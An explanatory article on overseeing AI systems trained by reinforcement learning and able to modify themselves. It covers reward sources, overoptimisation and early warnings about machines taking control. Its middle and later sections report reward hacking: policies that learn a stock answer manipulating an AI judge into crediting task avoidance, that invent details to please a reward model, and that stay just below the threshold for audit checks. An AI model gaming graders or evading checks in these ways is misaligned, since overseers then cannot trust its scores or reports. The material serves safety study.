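# Overseeing AI systems that learn by trial and error and modify themselves

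## How machines learn from reward and how they can modify themselves

Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use it to train game-playing programs, robots, and the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model first learns by imitating existing text. Reinforcement learning can improve it further because a person or program only has to score the model's answers, not supply the right ones in advance.

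Some of these systems can also alter themselves. A coding assistant may edit the instructions it will follow on its next task, store notes for later use, or write part of the code that trains its successor. Overseeing such a system means setting, checking and correcting what it learns and does, and being able to stop it. The main difficulty, present even in the simplest learning system, is that people choose the score, but the system learns by trial and error how to earn it, and they may not have foreseen the behaviour it learns.

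### The learning loop

The loop runs from situation to action to reward to update, then repeats. For a checkers program, the situation is the board and the action is a move. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, including the user's question, and the action is the next word, or the whole answer if the response is treated as a single step. An agent is a model that works through many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and its actions change the situations it meets later. If it deletes a file, the file is missing at the next step. Mathematicians call such a loop a Markov decision process, or a "partially observable" one when the system sees only part of its surroundings. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes language-model agents in these terms.

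The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a language model, the policy is stored in the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine the model's output. The reward is the number that training is designed to increase, and the grader is the source of that number. The grader can be a person, a set of automatic tests, a scoring guide, or a reward model, which is a second model trained on human judgements to predict which answer people would prefer.

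A training environment combines a task with its tools, data and grader. A typical coding environment might contain a copy of a software project with a known fault, a command line for working on it, and tests that return 1 if the repaired program passes and 0 if it fails. Developers run the model through many such environments and periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the model at one point in its training. Checkpoints let them go back if the run goes wrong and compare the model before and after a stretch of training to see what the training changed.

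### One update, worked by hand

Suppose that a model can give only two answers to a question, A and B. Its weights hold one number for each answer, called a preference, and both preferences start at 0. A standard formula, the softmax, turns preferences into probabilities:

probability of A = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the two preferences and e is about 2.718. When both preferences are 0, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), so each answer starts at 50%.

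The model now picks an answer at random according to these probabilities, and A comes up. The grader gives it a reward of 1. The policy-gradient rule, on which most reinforcement learning for language models builds, moves the preferences in the direction that makes the sampled answer more probable, and it scales the move by the reward. With a learning rate (the setting for the size of each step) of 1, the arithmetic is:

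- change in a = learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of A) = 1 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.5
- change in b = −(learning rate × reward × probability of B) = −(1 × 1 × 0.5) = −0.5

The new probability of A is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or 1.649 / (1.649 + 0.607), which is 73%. If A is chosen again and earns another reward of 1, its probability rises to 82%, and a third such reward raises it to 87%. The steps shrink because the factor (1 − probability of A) shrinks. If the first reward had been 0, the probability would have stayed at 50%, and if it had been −1, the probability would have fallen to 27%. The learning rate of 1 makes the numbers easy to follow. At a rate of 0.01, the same first reward would raise A from 50% to about 50.25%, and real training consists of many small steps like this.

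The rule uses only the answer's probability and the grader's score, so a wrong answer that the grader passes by mistake gets the same increase in probability as a right one. If the grader would have given 1 to either answer, and chance had picked B first, B's probability would now be 73%.

Developers reduce the effect of chance by comparing each reward with an average. Suppose A earns 1 and B earns 0, so the average is 0.5. Sampling A then gives a score of +0.5 and sampling B gives −0.5. Either result raises the probability of A to 62%, so the model also learns from its failures. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, does this with several answers to the same question. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, traces the method to the DeepSeekMath model and notes that it needs no separate model to estimate the expected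 reward. In a simplified version, four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have an average of 0.25, so the successful answer scores +0.75 and each of the others scores −0.25. The comparison removes some noise, but it cannot correct a grader that gives the 1 to the wrong answer.

Longer tasks add another difficulty because a single reward covers many actions. UT Austin's teaching page *Samuel's Checkers Program* explains that when a program wins a game, it is hard to tell which moves deserve the reward. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and the worked example can be extended to show it. Suppose a coding model has a 50% chance of repairing a fault properly and, independently, a 50% chance of leaving a misleading comment in the code. The tests check only the repair. On one attempt the model does both and earns a reward of 1. The probability of each then rises to 73%, even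 though the comment had no effect on the reward.

Over many attempts, the pushes on the comment tend to cancel, because the model earns rewards both with it and without it. But if a habit makes reward even slightly more likely, the pushes favor it on average and add up. Suppose a grader passes 60% of answers written in a confident tone and 50% of equally good answers written in a plain one, and the model starts out using each tone half the time. The average push toward confidence is then 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05 per attempt, compared with 1 for the single rewarded answer in the first example. The update strengthens whatever preceded the reward, whether or not anyone wanted it. This is the root of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

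### The first learning machines

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed teaching machines by reward and punishment before any machine could make good use of the idea. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing estimated that writing a program to imitate an adult mind would take about sixty workers fifty years. As a quicker method, Turing proposed writing a simpler program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat "the events which led up to it", and a punishment signal would make it less likely to repeat the events just before. Under this definition, a reward reinforces the events that preceded it, regardless of what the teacher intended. Turing added that the definition assumes no feelings on the machine's part.

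Turing also saw that rewards convey little information. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information passed on cannot exceed the number given. A thousand pass-or-fail grades carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, roughly a line and a half of typed text. The designers have to convey everything else they care about some other way. Turing suggested giving orders in a symbolic language through what the paper calls "unemotional" channels. A present-day language model gets most of its knowledge from text before reinforcement learning starts, which is why scores that carry so little information can accomplish as much as they do.

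Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behavior to some extent. Overseers today are in a fairly similar position.

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel described an IBM 704 program that learned, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than he did. The program looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting boards with a weighted sum of features, such as how freely each side could move. It could learn before a game ended because, after each of its own moves, it compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one. If the later score was higher, the first estimate had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted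 in the position's favour.

For practice, the program played against itself as two players, which Samuel named Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring system. If Alpha lost too often (the usual limit was three games), the program set Alpha's most important adjustable weight to zero to correct a likely mistake in its learning. Samuel could also manually return the program to an earlier state, or switch off learning and compare the program's choices with moves that checkers masters recommended. Developers still test changes before adopting them, return to earlier checkpoints, and evaluate models with their weights fixed.

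Samuel did not let the program alter one feature, its advantage in pieces over the opponent. Samuel assumed that having more pieces is good and computed this term separately. If the term's sign is reversed, Samuel wrote, the program plays "give-away" checkers, in which it tries to lose its pieces, and learning makes it better at losing them. The learning procedure works equally well with either sign, so Samuel described the sign as "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task" and left it to the experimenter to set.

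Turing had asked how a machine's rules can change if they completely describe how it will behave. His answer was that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, while the rules that govern those changes stay fixed, and he suggested a comparison with the United States Constitution. In Samuel's program, the adjustable weights correspond to ordinary law, and the update procedure and the piece-advantage term correspond to the constitution. A system that modifies itself may be able to change more of its constitution, and how much depends on which of its parts it modifies.

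### Three kinds of self-modification

A self-modification is a change to an AI system's weights, code, instructions, memory or training that the system itself proposes or makes. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a system's weights but is not self-modification, because the developers run the training and choose the tasks, the grader and the update rule, while the system neither proposes nor makes the change.

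Liu and colleagues describe an agent as a model and a harness, their word for the workflows, memory, skills, tools and running controls around the model. The agent operates in an environment, and a further component, the improver, proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. They write the process as X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k)), which means that the improver I uses the feedback Φ to turn version k of whatever is changing into version k+1. The improver has its own version number because it can change too. Under this scheme, redrafting an answer within one task doesn't count as lasting improvement, because the system starts the next task unchanged.

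Changes to the weights are the closest to ordinary training, but they count as self-modification when the system produces its own training data. In STaR, one of many methods that Liu and colleagues survey, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, a filter discards some of the attempts, and the model trains on the rest. Another method, Absolute Zero, also has the model invent the problems, and checks the solutions by running code. The developers still set the update rule, but they no longer choose everything the model trains on.

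The second kind leaves the weights alone and changes the code, instructions and memory around them. For example, an agent might fail a task because it did not run the tests before handing in its work, then add a line to its instruction file telling it to run them every time. On the next task, the same model reads the changed file and behaves differently. A safety test of the model alone would miss this change, because it is in the file.

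In the third kind of self-modification, an AI system helps build its successor. It may write training tasks for the next model, filter its data, grade its answers, or program the software that trains it. The current system doesn't change, so "self" is a loose term that applies more to the line of models than to any one of them. When each successor is better at building the next, the process becomes recursive self-improvement.

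The three kinds differ a good deal in speed, and in how easily people can reverse them.

| Kind of change | What changes | How fast | How to undo it | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the model | Seconds to minutes for one update; days to months for a training run | Reload an earlier checkpoint, if someone saved one | Actions the changed model took; copies of it elsewhere |
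| Code, instructions and memory around a fixed model | Programs, text files and stored notes | Seconds, with effect from the next step or task | Restore the earlier files, if a record of versions exists | Later notes that built on the bad one; actions already taken |
| A successor's training | Tasks, data, graders and training code for another model | Usually weeks or months before the effect shows | Discard the successor, repair what went into it, and train again | Flawed data or graders that other models share; copies already released |

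Reloading a checkpoint removes everything the model learned after it, both good and bad. In the worked update, the preference for answer A is about 0.77 after two rewards, but that number doesn't show how much each reward contributed. In a real network, millions of lessons overlap in the same weights, which makes it hard to remove just one. By contrast, anyone who can read an instruction file can delete a single line and keep the rest.

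Changes to an agent's instruction file are the easiest to read and reverse, but they can also happen the fastest. An agent can rewrite the file hundreds of times before anybody looks at it, so being able to read and reverse the changes helps only if the record is complete and somebody checks it often enough. With a successor model, developers have plenty of time to review a change, at least in principle, because a whole training run separates the change from its effect. But it is hard to trace a fault in the finished model to one task or grader among the thousands used to train it.

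### Wiener's warning, Samuel's reply and Good's prediction

Within a year of Samuel's paper, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the classic statement of the problem of speed. His argument drew on the checkers program. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may in principle come to understand anything a machine does, but warned that they may do so long after the machine has finished. If a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

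Wiener compared the overseer of a machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they get no sense of where their limbs are. An off switch, like a working muscle, is no use to someone who lacks the information to decide when to use it. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

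Samuel disagreed, and replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. Samuel wrote that "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces in abridged form. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer set. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Later still, commenting on one of Wiener's papers in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

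Samuel was right that nothing magical happens. The give-away checkers player does exactly what the sign of one term implies. But that example supports Wiener's case at least as much, because a programmer who gets the sign wrong gets a machine that pursues the wrong goal with growing skill. The surviving passage of Samuel's reply also doesn't address the possibility that a machine could follow its programmer's rules exactly and still finish before the programmer notices that the rules were bad.

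Modern systems have also weakened Samuel's premise. A developer who trains a language model specifies a grader and an update rule, but not how the model should proceed in each case. Turing had already remarked in 1950 that once machines learn, it is odd to insist that they can only carry out orders people know how to give.

The statistician I. J. Good extended the argument to machines that build machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, which could do the same in turn. Good expected this to produce an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good did not claim to know how the later machines would work, asking, "who am I to guess what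 principles they will devise?"

Turing had voiced a similar expectation in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes him as saying that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in a book excerpt on the reading site Bookmate). Human control would then depend on the machine's cooperation, so an overseer would want some way to check whether the machine is docile and to act if it is not.

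### What oversight means

Laws and standards often call for "human oversight" of AI without specifying what it requires. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) cite the European Union's AI Act as an example, and draw on management research and control theory to divide what they call supervision into control and oversight. Control is operational. It is applied before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, such as by programming a limit on what an agent may do. Oversight, such as a review of last month's errors, either takes place after the event or belongs to policy and governance. It works by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving people incentives to avoid future ones.

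They also distinguish active oversight, which keeps people involved while the system runs or is tested, from passive oversight, which does not. Red-teaming, where testers try to make a system fail before its release, is active. Accident reporting and alarms that call a person when something unusual happens are passive. Oversight and control depend on each other. Oversight meant to prevent harm needs some means of control, since an alarm is useless if nobody who hears it can intervene.

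Manheim and Homewood class shutdown procedures as control. In the wider sense common in discussions of AI safety, oversight takes in both halves of what they call supervision, and for systems that learn and modify themselves the wider sense is the practical one, because the same people often have to notice a fault and stop the run. The work then comprises several tasks:

- choosing the feedback that the system learns from;
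- finding the places where the reward and the real task come apart, and closing them;
- watching the training and testing what the model has learned to pursue;
- stopping, correcting or rolling back the system when something goes wrong;
- keeping track of the changes that agents make to their own code, instructions and memory;
- deciding which proposed self-modifications to keep, by means of an acceptance test;
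- supervising AI systems that help to build their successors;
- checking the developers themselves from outside.

Manheim and Homewood's narrower terms are still useful for sorting these tasks by what each one needs. They treat training on human feedback as control in advance, and by the same reasoning, choosing a reward and refusing a bad self-modification are also control. This kind of control requires someone to say beforehand what is acceptable. If nobody can specify that completely, a person has to judge cases as they arise, and is limited by attention and reaction time. An engine's fuel injection, for example, runs too fast for anyone to supervise in real time, so engineers build the limits into the device.

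Overseers must be able to detect failures, which requires understanding the system. Manheim and Homewood use code written by language models as an example of where that understanding is lacking. Automatic tests can check such code, but watching the changes in real time is of little use, since even the developers of a complex program often do not know what a given change will do. Manheim and Homewood are equally sceptical of arrangements in which a "human in the loop" approves decisions but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to refuse them.

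Self-modification makes oversight harder. Control theory assumes a known system and adequate feedback from it, but a system that rewrites its instructions overnight is no longer exactly the one its overseers studied. Manheim and Homewood describe a similar problem when a system's use changes. A self-driving car may be safe because a passenger can take the wheel when rain blinds its sensors. If the same car carries children without an adult, no one can take over, even though the car itself hasn't changed. They conclude that operators must reassess their oversight whenever a system's use changes. Operators have the same reason to reassess a system that can change itself, but far more often.

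## Choosing the feedback the machine learns from

Training strengthens whatever behavior the grader scores highly, so developers determine much of what a system will learn when they choose the grader, before training begins. Developers of language models use four main sources of reward: people who compare answers, AI models that judge answers against written principles, automatic tests, and scoring guides that a model applies point by point. These sources differ in cost per answer and in how much of the task they cover.

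### Human comparisons

Most people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to rate each one consistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without access to the true score. Contractors watched pairs of clips of the agents' behavior, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to pick the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agents trained on its predictions while the contractors kept comparing newer clips.

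The reward model turns choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two options have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scored option's chance rises to 73% with a difference of 1, 88% with a difference of 2, and 98% with a difference of 4. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The model's error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If it scores A two points above B, the error is 0.13 when the person picks A and 2.13 when the person picks B, in which case the update moves the two scores closer together. People also make mistakes on easy comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one response in ten is random, which lowers the 88% to 84%.

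With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots that trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, without anyone writing a reward for backflips. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, which was close to the roughly $25 they paid for computing.

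Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

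The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. The models' accuracy was therefore close to the limit set by human disagreement, and more comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped much. Ouyang and colleagues also changed the contractors' instructions, putting helpfulness first for the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation, so the reward and the test measured somewhat different things.

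Human comparisons suit tasks where people recognise a good result but cannot write down what makes it good, such as tone or natural-looking movement. They work less well when people cannot tell good results from bad ones, and they fail when the policy reaches situations that nobody has compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model for the table-tennis game Pong captured only part of the aim. The player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

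### AI judgements under written principles

A language model can make the comparisons instead of people, if someone writes down what it should look for. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, an early example from 2022, a model read two answers and picked the one that better fitted a written principle. A reward model then learned from these picks.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a paper on a Chinese reasoning model, shows the precautions needed when a model labels which answer is better. A judge model may favour an answer because it comes first, so DeepSeek had it judge each pair four times, with the answers in random positions, and averaged the results. It kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also matched the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers across the data so that the reward model would not learn to favour longer answers. This procedure produced 66,000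 pairs without human comparisons.

Developers can also have a judge model score every answer during training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave judges rules on following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, and had them mark each answer from 0 to 9. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave the mark immediately. Running the reasoning judges took 32 graphics processors for about 120 hours, or 3,840 processor-hours, in addition to the same amount for the model being trained.

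The experiment used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of ground truth, both to label the smaller judges' training data and to score the finished policies. Policies trained under the quick judges earned rising rewards while their scores from the large model fell. Policies trained under the reasoning judges scored very well with the large model, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned a stock response that avoided the task and led the judge to treat avoiding it as correct. The same approach worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, in a public creative-writing benchmark, where a small 8-billion-parameter model ranked above several leading models.

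Liu, Yu and colleagues had added a rule against manipulative answers before the main experiment, but it did not prevent this. Their result also shows that an ordinary accuracy test reveals little about a judge. After fine-tuning, the quick and the reasoning judges agreed with the large model to a fairly similar degree on a fixed set of answers. They differed sharply once a policy was trained against them, because training pushes the policy toward answers that the judge gets wrong.

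AI judgements suit large volumes of work in which a careful reader could spot the faults from the text alone. They are a poor choice when the judgement depends on facts the AI cannot check, and adding a second AI judge gives limited reassurance if both share a weakness.

### Automatic tests

For some tasks, a short program can check the answer by comparing the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from rewards based on such checks and an equally weighted reward for keeping to the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

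Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, so the checker graded about 5.3 million answers. Human graders working at four seconds per answer, the pace of the Atari contractors, would have needed about 5,900 hours, and mathematics takes longer to check than a video clip. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this work because it had found that policies exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes more computing.

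The policy update used group-relative scoring. Besides subtracting the average reward of the answers to a question, the full formula divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of spread:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose the model gives eight answers. The two right ones get a reward of 1 and the six wrong ones get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer scores 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If only one answer in eight is right, it scores +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group, because no answer differs from the average.

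The formula also shows how a faulty test distorts the scores. If the checker passes one of the six wrong answers, three answers earn 1, and each scores +1.29. The wrong answer then scores as high as the right ones, and each right answer scores about a quarter less than it would have with a correct test.

Tests are easy to run, but someone has to write them and know the right answer or behaviour. They suit mathematics, programming and formal logic, but they don't measure anything nobody wrote a test for. For example, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages, but this didn't affect whether its final number was right. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, even though it made performance slightly worse.

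Much of what people ask of language models also has no such test. Ouyang and colleagues sorted their customers' requests in 2022 and found that about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% were for classification or question answering, which are the easiest to mark automatically.

### Scoring guides

A scoring guide, or rubric, lists the points a good answer should meet and gives each a weight. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each point, and the reward is the weight of the points met divided by the total weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a guide of 7 to 20 points for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. In one version of the method, an essential point had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

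A guide with one point of each kind, for example, has a total weight of 2.9. An answer that misses only the important point scores 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76, while an answer that misses only the essential point still scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how much polish can make up for a missing fact. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole guide and asking for a single overall mark, which avoids fixed weights but makes it harder to see how the judge reached the mark.

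On a set of 1,000 medical conversations with guides written by physicians, a model trained on a judge's plain ratings scored 23.9%. Training on AI-written guides raised this to 32.0%, or to 35.9% if the AI had seen a good reference answer when writing them. Training on guides written by people gave 34.8%. The guides' value therefore seems to come more from the expert knowledge in the reference answer than from who writes them. A single generic list for all questions did worse than guides written for each question.

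In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found two separate ways that rubrics fail. In one, the judge may give credit that an answer does not deserve. They measured this by taking the rubric points for which the model being trained had newly begun to earn credit, and calculating the share that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With a cheap judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger, more expensive judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The judge's typical errors were accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting a claim that the answer only implied.

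A better judge does not help if the guide leaves something out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that in the same experiment, with the strong judge, graders who used the guide preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while graders who compared the answers without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. About 90% of the guides' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a particular fact or a recommendation to see a doctor. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, which met more of the guides' points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. The evidence linking the guides' design to this decline is correlational, but a causal link is plausible because a list of things to include gives the model no reason to leave anything out.

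Scoring guides suit work in which experts can name the parts of a good answer, such as medical advice or a scientific explanation. People can read and correct a guide more easily than a reward model. Guides take more resources than plain ratings, because each question needs its own guide and each answer needs a judge capable of applying it.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Reward models and judges are most reliable on answers like those they learned from, which usually came from the starting model or something close to it. Many developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from that model:

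training signal = reward − β × log(probability of the answer now / its probability under the starting model)

β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start has 0.23 subtracted from its reward. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, expressed in nats. A policy that began by giving two answers equally often and now gives one of them 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.37 nats.

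The best policy under this penalty has an exact formula, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use in their experiments in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one answer has a starting probability of 1% and a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. Its probability rises to only 2.7% when β is 1, but to 60% when β is 0.2 and to more than 99% when β is 0.1.

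The arithmetic is the same if the grader gave that reward by mistake. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes more generally that the penalty depends on the two models' probabilities, not on which answers are correct. A tight limit on drift will keep exploitation of the grader rare if the starting model rarely exploits it, but won't prevent exploitation if the starting model already does so often.

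Developers disagree about whether to use the penalty when automatic tests supply the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports the argument that dropping it lets the model explore more freely and reduces the memory needed for training. *DeepSeek-R1* kept the penalty but set its weight, β, to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. Because the reference model is replaced, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move over the whole run. The case for dropping the penalty is weaker when the grader is a learned model, although Liu, Yu and colleagues left it out of their experiments with AI judges because it had brought no improvement.

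### Overoptimisation

If training goes on long enough against an imperfect reward, the reward can keep rising while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect systematically. Asking people to judge quality at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from these labels, and policies then trained on the smaller models' scores. At every point, the researchers could compare the score used to train the policy with the gold score.

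They increased the pressure in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the weights alone: the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its divergence from the starting model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

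R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in true quality, d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β has nothing to do with the penalty above). The first constant measures how much quality improves at the start, and the second how quickly errors in the reward model eat into the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5 and is back at its starting level at d = 10. The table also shows the reward itself, on the simple assumption that it rises in step with d.

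| d | Divergence (nats) | Reward | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

These constants are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n only up to about 10 nats, or d = 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would take roughly 200 billion answers to each question. Their evidence for the shape of the curve is good within that range, because the formula they chose after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers then predicted the results for 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d), but needed far more divergence to reach the same reward.

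Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, while fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not overoptimise more. The drift penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that overoptimisation also occurs, with the same kind of curve, in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

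Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how the safe amount of drift depends on the number of comparisons. Their theory treats training as choosing the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of 100 draws lies on average at most 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 at most 4.3, and the best of a million at most 5.3. Developers use comparisons to identify the good draws, so each hundredfold increase in data brings a smaller improvement than the last. The safe amount of drift grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the gain in quality grows with the square root of that logarithm.

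In experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained 99% of the variation in the best gold score for the smallest reward model, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The labels again came from a large model, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy. If the result holds for human judgements, developers cannot offset doubled training pressure by doubling the number of comparisons.

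During overoptimisation, true quality sometimes levels off instead of falling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* when they trained small policies with a moderate drift penalty. The reward kept climbing, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady progress. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality.

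In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training worsened the faults that the reward model rewarded, but not those it merely failed to penalise. They used two reward models trained on the same data and equally accurate on held-out comparisons. One tended to give high scores to confident detail, and the other to answers that looked diligent. The researchers then asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. Policies trained with the first reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained with the second invented details less often, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Neither reward model penalised agreement with a user's mistaken suggestion, and that fault stayed at about its original level.

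Occasional checks by a better grader reduced the problem. Wang and colleagues replaced the reward on a random share of answers with the better grader's score, and subtracted a penalty if the ordinary reward had been far too high. Frequent small penalties worked better than rare, heavy ones, which barely helped. Raising the share of checked answers from 2% to 20% while keeping the expected penalty the same (for example, by cutting each penalty from 10 to 1) improved the policy's win rate by about four percentage points. When the checks followed a fixed rule, there were early signs that policies learned to stay just below the threshold that would trigger one.

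Another way to limit the damage is to stop training at the right moment. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' cheap judge, performance on an outside medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward was still rising. They found that they could estimate when the peak occurred without any outside judge by comparing the probabilities the policy assigned to a set of answers with and without the scoring guide in its context. The gap between these probabilities stopped closing within 100 steps of the peak in true quality.

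### Work that people cannot easily judge

All these checks need a person or model who can tell good work from bad. A reviewer may not be able to do this for a long proof or a 100,000-line program. Researchers have proposed several ways to help a weaker overseer judge such work, and three have received the most attention.

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human or a weaker model picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), expected a lie to be harder to defend than to expose. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. They can compare their values at the midpoint to find which half contains the disagreement, then do the same with that half. After ten rounds a single step is left, and the judge can check it by hand.

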